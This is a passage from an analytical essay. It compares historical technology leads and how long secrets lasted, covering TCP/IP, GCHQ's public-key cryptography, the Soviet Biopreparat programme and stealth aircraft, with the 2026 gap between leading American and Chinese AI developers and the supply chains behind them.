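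Researchers from several countries, including Pouzin, Davies and Crocker, had formed the International Network Working Group in 1972 to work on connecting networks, with Vint Cerf of Stanford University as chairman. Gérard Le Lann, an engineer on CYCLADES, spent some time with the ARPANET team. Cerf and Kahn showed the group a first version of their protocol, or set of rules, at a meeting in England in September 1973, and published it in May 1974. It is hard to say how much CYCLADES influenced the protocol, because Kahn's radio work gave him his own reason to move error-checking to the ends. But the French network was the first to do this in practice.

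ARPA paid teams at Stanford, Bolt Beranek and Newman, and University College London to write separate versions of the software, and within about a year all three worked together. The designers later split the protocol into the Internet Protocol (IP), which addresses and forwards packets, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which recovers lost ones. Voice calls could then use IP alone, because a listener would rather miss a fragment of speech than wait for it. On 1 January 1983 every computer on ARPANET had to change to TCP/IP or lose normal contact with the others. Volunteers could write the rules, but having one funder made it far easier to switch every computer on a single day.

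The United States had little or no lead in packet switching, because Davies's laboratory in Britain was running a pilot network in early 1969. Its lead in long-distance packet networks lasted a few years, until CYCLADES. As with the atomic bomb, Britain had the knowledge early but built late. It fell behind in packet networks because nobody there would pay for a national one. The government approved only one switch for Davies's laboratory. Engineers at the Post Office, which ran the telephones, were enthusiastic, but its commercial managers saw that telephone calls made more money.

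### The alternatives

CYCLADES did not last. Pouzin quarrelled for years with the French telephone authority, which was building its own packet network, Transpac. According to Pelkey's interview with Davies, the authority eventually broke up Pouzin's team and hired him. Transpac charged low prices, and the government required banks to use it.

Transpac also carried Minitel, an online service that the authority launched nationally in 1982. The authority gave away the terminals, and millions of French people used them to look up telephone numbers, book tickets and send messages years before the World Wide Web existed. Demand was so high that Transpac once broke down and had to drop some customers. But Minitel was a national system, and one authority ran the network and the billing. It hardly spread abroad, and it closed in 2012.

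In the early 1960s, the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov began work on a proposal for a national computer network, later called OGAS, to manage the planned economy. In 1970 the leadership declined to pay for the full plan. Ministries did not want to give up control of their information, and they built separate systems that could not easily communicate. The state never gave OGAS the top priority it had given the atomic bomb. Soviet computing was also well behind American computing.

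The most serious rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of international standards begun in the late 1970s. Russell (2013) writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* that the internet as we know it would never have existed if OSI had succeeded. Even the American government told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990. The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) thinks Russell's history focuses too much on committees, and that OSI failed largely because TCP/IP already had users. Dave Crocker (2013), who helped to oversee internet standards in 1992, recalls that even then an OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being adopted for the internet itself. A governing board chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the options, and their existing anger at the board reached a crisis point.

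### Did openness cause the internet's success?

Leiner and colleagues consider free access to the Requests for Comments a key to the internet's rapid growth, because teachers and new companies could use the actual specifications. By comparison, IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment each had their own protocol, but none became the common standard, and a computer maker had good reason not to depend on a competitor's design.

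The main evidence that openness was not the only reason TCP/IP succeeded is that OSI, its rival, was also an open standard and lost. TCP/IP had working software, which the University of California at Berkeley distributed with a version of the Unix operating system that many researchers used. TCP/IP also had the American government's money. The Defense Department required it in many of its purchases. The National Science Foundation made it compulsory on its own network in 1985, spent $200 million on the network programme between 1986 and 1995, and paid for a university's connection only if all qualified users on campus could have access.

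Even companies that wanted to follow the published rules also needed tacit knowledge, which the inventors shared with them in person. In the early 1980s, dozens of firms were adding TCP/IP to their products without really understanding how it was supposed to work. In 1985, about 250 of their staff attended a three-day workshop where 50 of the inventors and researchers told them what still did not work.

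Openness was probably necessary for a network that joined rival companies and countries, but the internet also needed a funder that would pay for years without a profit and insist on one standard.

### Influence without a monopoly

Every computer on the internet needs a unique address, and somebody has to keep the master list of names, such as those ending in .com or .fr. At first the Stanford Research Institute kept the names, and Jon Postel, a researcher in California, managed the numbers that protocols used. The US government paid for both. In 1998 a non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over this work under the supervision of the US Department of Commerce. The department stopped supervising it in October 2016.

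While it lasted, this supervision gave the American government a say over the master list that no other government had. But it would have been of limited use against another country. Deleting a country's names would have disrupted its websites and email without cutting its cables. Other countries could also have set up their own list, so the American government's power depended on their willingness to keep using the American one.

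The American government has gained more practical influence through American companies. Many of the largest search, social media and cloud computing firms are American, and American courts and agencies can give them orders. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American intelligence was collecting foreigners' data from several of these firms. China limited this influence by blocking many American services and developing its own companies, while still using TCP/IP.

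### Why a network gains from sharing

Each new member makes a computer network more useful to the others, whereas the atomic bomb gave the United States less power over the Soviet Union once the Soviets had one too. Ten computers on one network can form 45 pairs, by the formula n(n − 1)/2. Two separate networks of ten can form 90 pairs in total, but if they join, the 20 computers can form 190. These counts overstate the benefit of joining, because not every pair needs to communicate.

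Even with networks, the leader may gain too little from sharing to want to do it. If a network of 90 computers joins one of ten, each computer in the small network gains 90 new contacts, while each in the large one gains only ten. A dominant company may prefer to keep its customers to itself. AT&T turned down Baran's network even when the Air Force offered to pay for it.

Like the bomb, a frontier AI model can be useful to its owner even if nobody else has one, since it can still write software or do research. A rival with an equally good model can take away customers or a military advantage, and the owner can sell access to millions of people without giving anyone the weights. The internet is therefore weak evidence that a leading developer will share its best model, although some developers do publish research or release weights. It is a better guide to the rules by which AI systems exchange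 data with one another and with other software. A developer benefits when others adopt its rules, so it has a reason to publish them, and it could keep some influence that way after rivals' models catch up.

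## Programmes whose secrets held for years

The atomic bomb, the satellite, the aeroplane and the internet all became famous, so they are a poor guide to how long secrets last. Historians can only write about programmes they have heard of, so histories leave out any programme that is still secret, and left out others for decades until they were revealed.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues against the common belief that large secrets always come out. To calculate how often secrets fail, we would need to know how many secrets there are in total, and nobody can count the ones that are still hidden. Hagen adds that a secret that comes out can still have succeeded, if it held for as long as its keepers needed.

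An invented example shows how large the error can be. Ten secret programmes begin in the same year. Five become public after 5 years, three after 20 and two after 60. A historian writing 30 years after the start knows of only eight, and calculates that they stayed secret for 10.6 years on average. The average for all ten is 20.5 years.

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages sent in the Enigma cipher and called the results Ultra. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) describes how officials hid this after 1945. They told official historians about Ultra but made them sign a promise to leave it out, and they checked the memoirs of generals and ministers. They doubted the secret would last, because anyone who compared German and British records could see that the Allies had reacted too quickly to be relying on ordinary spies. It lasted until the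 early 1970s, even though tens of thousands of people had worked on Ultra and wartime deception. Historians then had to rewrite much of the war's history.

A historian of wartime secrets writing in 1960 would have known about the atomic spies but not about Ultra, the intelligence from German messages decoded at Bletchley Park, and so might have concluded that big secrets leak. Ultra was still hidden from the public, but it had leaked to Moscow during the war. John Cairncross, who had given Moscow the British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible, later worked at Bletchley Park and passed on decoded messages.

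Public-key cryptography, the Soviet biological weapons programme and American stealth aircraft also stayed hidden for a decade or more. All three eventually became public, so they show that such secrecy is possible but not how common it is.

### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Before its invention, the sender and recipient had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard vast quantities of keys. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the method to leaving copies of your open padlock at every post office. Anyone can use one to lock a box, but only you have the key to open it.

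In the 1960s James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a way to protect phone calls. The recipient adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so an eavesdropper cannot make out the speech. The two callers need no shared secret, because the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he wondered in bed one night whether written messages could also be encrypted without a shared secret. Within minutes he proved that they could in theory, and he wrote up the proof in January 1970, but he did not have a practical method.

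Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. It depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. With small numbers it works like this:

1. The recipient chooses two primes, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and sends out their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 2. She raises it to the power 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18.
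3. The recipient uses the two primes to work out two secret powers, 5 and 3. He divides 18⁵ by 7 and 18³ by 5, and gets a remainder of 2 each time.
4. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both divisions is 2, so that is the message.

An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, added another method. Williamson (1974) set out an early version in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* and later found a simpler one. In the simpler version, two people agree publicly on a number *x* and a large number *q*. Each picks a secret number, *a* or *b*. One sends the remainder when *xᵃ* is divided by *q*, and the other sends the remainder for *xᵇ*. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and again takes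 the remainder. Both get the remainder for *xᵃᵇ*, which they can use as a key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same exchange in November 1976. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, they did not know of the British work, so they rediscovered the exchange independently. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a method almost identical to Cocks's. It became known by their initials, RSA. The table uses Ellis's dates for most of the work, but the date for Diffie's first idea comes from his own *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*.

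| Step | GCHQ | Open researchers | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | Spring 1975 | About 5 years |
| A method based on primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The key exchange | Written up in August 1976, after some delay | November 1976 | At least 3 months |

GCHQ revealed its work on public-key cryptography only in December 1997, some 20 years after it had lost its lead. During those 20 years the method was publicly known. Who had invented it first was still secret, though even that partly leaked. Campbell reports in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that Diffie became suspicious in the early 1980s, when the head of America's National Security Agency (NSA) said in a speech that the NSA had discovered such methods years before. Campbell thinks it more likely that the NSA had learned of the British work.

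A historian of mathematics complained that the agency had released only web versions of the papers, which it could have altered. Diffie accepted the British claim anyway.

GCHQ gained almost nothing from its lead. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency thought seriously about using his method but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Secrecy also made the method harder to check, because GCHQ's researchers couldn't consult outside experts as freely as university researchers could. Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory.

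Campbell blames secrecy for wasting the discovery. American engineers who designed equipment to verify arms control treaties learned of public-key cryptography from *Scientific American*, and by 1986 their monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site were using RSA. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use it, a secure telephone, came long after the academic work. The high cost explains why GCHQ did not use the method in 1973, but Campbell's criticism seems fair for later years, when computers became cheaper and the agency apparently still did little with it.

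### Biopreparat

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger one that would use the new techniques of genetic engineering. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and came into force in 1975. The Soviet programme continued until 1992.

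*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which was far behind Western biology. He is supposed to have said that the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be invented, but former weapons scientists agreed that he did more than anyone to win political support for the programme.

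The programme's nominally civilian branch, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Biopreparat was much easier to hide than a missile force, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and Biopreparat did make medicines. Institutes belonging to the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture also worked on the programme. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions on the weapons. The Guardian (2001) reports that Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, said he did not realise for a long time that his work broke the treaty.

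Western governments had some warning. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a breach of the treaty, but a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. Many Western officials thought biological weapons were hard to control and of little use to a country with nuclear missiles, so they had little reason to look for a huge programme.

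Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 while attending a scientific conference. He revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. He also described research on low-flying cruise missiles that would spray germs, and said that his team had made a form of plague that could survive in the air. The Soviet government denied having such a programme. In 1992 Ken Alibek, an army colonel who had spent 17 years in Biopreparat, moved to the United States. He says in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty, and ordered an end to it.

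The main secret therefore held for about 18 years, from the decision of around 1971 until Pasechnik's defection. Parts of it are still secret. Russia has not released the official documents, and later Russian officials have said the programme was purely defensive. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy. Zilinskas points out that neither volume contains the words "biology" or "biological". A historian who relied on that study would not have known that the programme existed.

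It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union had a technical lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. But the United States had stopped competing, and the Soviet Union was still behind in the underlying biology. No rival caught up with the programme. It shrank because the Soviet state collapsed and Yeltsin ordered it to stop, and more than half of Biopreparat's scientists left.

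The Soviet Union also gained little power from its secret weapons, since a hidden weapon cannot deter an enemy. Some of the people who built them believed they were in a race. The KGB told scientists that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons, although the KGB's leaders probably knew this was false. Soviet officials who visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 complained that they had seen it only superficially. In Belfield's examples of false races, rivals hid what they were doing, but here the Americans had announced that they were stopping and had let foreigners visit.

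### Stealth aircraft

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the ones that an aircraft reflects back. Engineers can make an aircraft hard to detect by shaping it so that most of the waves bounce off in other directions, and by covering it with materials that absorb them. Small reductions in the reflection help little, because the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of the reflection's strength. An aircraft that reflects one-sixteenth as much can get only twice as close before it is detected. To cut the distance from 200 kilometres to 20, engineers have to reduce the reflection 10,000-fold. At that level, even the waves scattered by the wing edges matter.

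The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to calculate those waves and published his theory openly in Moscow in 1962. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971. An engineer at Lockheed, an American aircraft company, found the translation and used the theory in a computer program that predicted how an aircraft made of flat panels would appear on radar. According to MiGFlug's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk*, the design was possible only because of Ufimtsev's equations. Soviet designers could have read the same book but did not build such an aircraft. The Americans kept the aircraft secret, but its most important theory had been in print for 15 years when the first one flew.

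Lockheed built two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue. The first flew in the Nevada desert on 1 December 1977, as Ponder recounts in *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*. *Stealth*, by DARPA (the later name of ARPA, which paid for ARPANET), calls Have Blue the first practical combat stealth aircraft. The F-117, a bomber based on Have Blue, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. Lockheed delivered 59 production aircraft.

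The Air Force kept the F-117 at Tonopah, a remote base in Nevada, and flew it only at night. It also flew ordinary A-7 attack jets from the base to explain why so many people worked there. Officials denied that the F-117 existed until 10 November 1988, according to doc.surf's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk*.

The shape and performance of the F-117 stayed secret after its existence had become an open secret. MiGFlug is therefore right that the secret held remarkably well, and The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk* is also right to describe years of speculation in the press. The US defence secretary announced in August 1980 that the country could build aircraft that were very hard for radar to detect, and journalists then guessed that a stealth fighter was flying. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of it, but the model had smooth curves and looked nothing like the real aircraft.

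American secrecy about stealth lasted 11 years from the first flight of Have Blue, but the American lead lasted about three times as long. Russia first flew a stealth fighter, the Su-57, in January 2010, 32 years after Have Blue, and China flew its J-20 a year later. West German engineers had designed a stealth aircraft with flat panels in the 1980s, but they tested only models before the project ended. For most of those 32 years, rivals knew that stealth worked and roughly how, but they lacked the special materials, the experience of building to such precise shapes, and the money. Russia was too poor in the 1990s to pay for many new aircraft of any kind. In 1999 Serbian forces shot down an F-117, which gave other countries a chance to study the wreckage.

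### What helped the secrets last

| Programme | Size | Hidden for | Technical lead | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's cryptography | Three inventors | Almost 28 years | 3 to 5 years for the main steps | Independent rediscovery |
| Biopreparat | Tens of thousands of staff | About 18 years | Unclear, since the main rival had stopped | Soviet collapse and Yeltsin's order |
| Stealth aircraft | Two test aircraft and 59 production F-117s | 11 years | 32 years to the next first flight | Russian and Chinese programmes |

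In these cases, how long a programme stayed secret had little relation to how long its lead lasted. GCHQ kept its secret longest but had a short lead, while the United States stayed ahead in stealth aircraft for two decades after showing them to the public.

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, offers a way to compare secrets. A secret is deep when outsiders do not know that anything is hidden from them, and shallow when they know a secret exists but not what it is, so they can search for it. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. GCHQ's discovery was a very deep secret, while stealth became a shallow one in 1980.

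Small groups keep secrets more easily, but large groups have kept them too. Suppose 10,000 people know a secret, and each has the same independent chance of revealing it in any year. For the secret to have an even chance of lasting 30 years, each person's chance of revealing it must be about one in 430,000 a year. The Ultra secret lasted almost that long with more people. It is hard to believe that anyone is that discreet, so the assumptions must be wrong. Most of the staff of a large programme know only a small part of it, as at Biopreparat. They also tend to share the same training, loyalties and fear of prosecution, and Pozen expects people who are alike to keep a secret better than a mixed group. A leak also does not always end a secret, because outsiders may not believe it.

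None of these programmes had to sell anything to the public. The Wright brothers could not find a buyer without revealing something about their aeroplane, whereas the Air Force was itself the buyer of the aircraft it kept secret. The programmes also gave outsiders little to see. Cocks needed only pencil and paper, Biopreparat's factories looked like ordinary ones, and the F-117 flew at night over a desert. The Manhattan Project hid even its enormous plants from most Americans, but not from Soviet spies.

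Biopreparat stayed hidden mainly because Western agencies put far less effort into finding biological weapons, which their own governments had given up, than into photographing Soviet missile bases. GCHQ also benefited from a lack of outside attention at first, because most cryptographers assumed that secret messages required a shared key. It lost its lead when Diffie and Hellman began working on the same problem independently, which GCHQ's secrecy could not prevent.

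## How far apart the leading AI developers are

In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the best public AI models. By most measures, the leading Chinese developers are between two and eight months behind them. The Soviet lead in satellites, which lasted just under four months, is the closest in length of the earlier leads. But AI keeps improving, so a developer that takes four months to match today's best model will still be behind then.

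### The three companies at the front

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names seven notable American developers but describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three. Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, each combine many tests into a single score. The October 2026 scores below come from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

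| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 | 53 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | – | 55 |

The two columns use different scales. On Epoch AI's scale, Google's best model was three points behind the leaders. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, differ by roughly eight points.

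The order of the leading developers depends on the tests and changes quickly. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index but was behind a Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index. The ten evaluations behind that second index include scientific programming and very hard exam questions, according to Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 on Epoch's index in early September, but five weeks later Google had almost caught up. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

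### How far behind the others are

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly show how far behind China is.

The AI researcher Raschka used general scores from Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and Barry used Epoch's cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies also ran their own tests. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July.

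| Source | Model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | Ergo (Amazon) | General | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | Five subjects | About 8 months |

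Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. Raschka's figure of about three months also includes the 29 days from that release to 3 December, so it measures how old the score was by then, not how long Moonshot took to match it. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and the lag to that date was 52 days.

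Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost six months behind the leading models when it came out. Being American and well funded is evidently not enough to put a company among the leaders.

Barry also counts the lag back from the date of writing, in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), which were released in March and April, seven and six months earlier. But *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so the lag at release was about a month shorter. Mantell and Stewart add that some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

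Chinese developers as a group tended to trail American ones by about eight months, according to trend lines that CAISI fitted to each country's best models. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Gul stresses that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. The group's lag depends on whichever company is doing best, and that company keeps changing, so one company's failure would do little to China's position. DeepSeek had the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May, Z.ai led AISI's cybersecurity tests of open-weight models in the summer, and Moonshot had the best open-weight model overall by November.

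### Why the figures disagree

The estimated gap between developers depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power of 2.3). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

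Some tests don't show this difference clearly. On one mathematics competition, the two models scored 97 and 100 per cent, too close to the maximum for a large gap to appear. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's scored 78. Developers can also tune a model for public tests or accidentally train it on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

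Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows how much estimates of the gap can vary for a single model. It came out in July 2026, seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested it had caught up with its American rivals, but casts doubt on that conclusion. Raschka's method puts it 95 days behind. The British and American institutes then tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2. One of the benchmarks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

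The gap may also be wider on longer tasks. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a longer lag for another unusual skill. The lag averages four months for general ability but is about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

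The private tests and the long tasks seem to be a better guide to whether one developer could control AI, because they are closer to work that nobody has prepared a model for. They suggest a lag of five months or more rather than two.

It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since fallen. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an individual's calculation, estimates that the lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, only 71 days behind, so the 9.8-month figure may reflect one weak period.

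All of these figures use release dates, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one writer compares the release dates of two models and finds a gap of under two months. Another replies that Anthropic was already using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, two months before announcing it, while Moonshot probably released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The second writer thinks the true gap was about six months.

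If we know when each developer finished its model, we can easily correct for the delay before release. Suppose the leader holds a finished model for three months before releasing it and the follower holds its model for two weeks. The real lag is then two and a half months longer than the gap between the release dates. Outsiders rarely know when a model was finished, and they cannot test it before release. Raschka therefore warns that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models. Outsiders cannot even be sure whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, because both have unreleased models.

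### Discoveries that two companies made separately

Two pairs of discoveries in late 2026 offer some evidence about those private models. The first pair concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of yes-or-no values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input.

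Anthropic's model had the central algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it did not copy OpenAI's result. We cannot tell from the release date how long OpenAI had had its own proof. Any remaining advantage disappeared once the result was public. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The companies handled the second pair differently. In early December 2026, they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency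 confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The companies withheld the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weakness or which company found one first. But the announcement turned what Pozen calls a deep secret into a shallow one, because every other developer now knows that a strong enough model can find such weaknesses, just as Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb could be built.

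The pairs suggest that the best private models at Anthropic and OpenAI had similar mathematical ability in the autumn of 2026. If either company had planned to be the only one with these results, it would probably have failed. GCHQ, by contrast, had Cocks's method for more than three years before anyone outside the agency rediscovered it.

But we cannot infer from two pairs how long a private lead usually lasts because, as with other secret programmes, nobody can count the discoveries that one company has kept to itself.

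The companies also may not have been fully independent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers still move between companies. Both companies build on the same published research, train their models in broadly similar ways and try them on the same famous problems. If their models reach a certain ability at about the same time, similar discoveries should follow, as they did among physicists after the news of fission in 1939.

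These are still independent rediscoveries, provided that neither company copied the other. They are good evidence that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can easily keep a lead over the other. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly a government or company without those methods and staff could catch up.

### When one developer was alone

OpenAI had the clearest period of sole leadership since 2020. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other company offered a model of similar general ability until Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. Measured by release dates, OpenAI's lead lasted about 11 months. According to its system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before release, so OpenAI's private lead may have been longer.

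The next such period was shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind the first closed model of its level. OpenAI released the o1 preview 130 days before DeepSeek-R1 came out.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call it the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

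How long Anthropic was ahead depends on which rival it is compared with. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic released Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyberattack ability it has seen. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and GPT-5.5 scored 162, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small, and Anthropic was alone near that level for only weeks.

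Open-weight developers took longer. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that they had already closed the gap, but Kimi K3's poor result a month later suggests that this was premature. In September, five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that comparable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

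By the autumn Moonshot had roughly matched a stronger Anthropic model, released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. They performed about equally, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot released its model's weights five months after Anthropic's model came out, so defenders had that long to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar attack capabilities.

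## What frontier AI depends on and how it spreads

No developer makes everything a frontier model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic own the weights of their models, but other companies manufacture the chips and memory and generate the electricity, and many of the ideas come from published research. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips and can restrict it to slow a foreign rival. They have much less control over knowledge, which leaves the leading companies by several routes.

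### The supply chain behind a model

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses lithography machines that project patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells such machines.

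| What a developer needs | Main suppliers | Who could deny it to a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | The United States, for American designs |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan and the United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The Netherlands and the United States |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | South Korea and the United States, acting together |
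| Electricity | Local power companies | Nobody |
| Published research | Universities and companies in many countries | Nobody |

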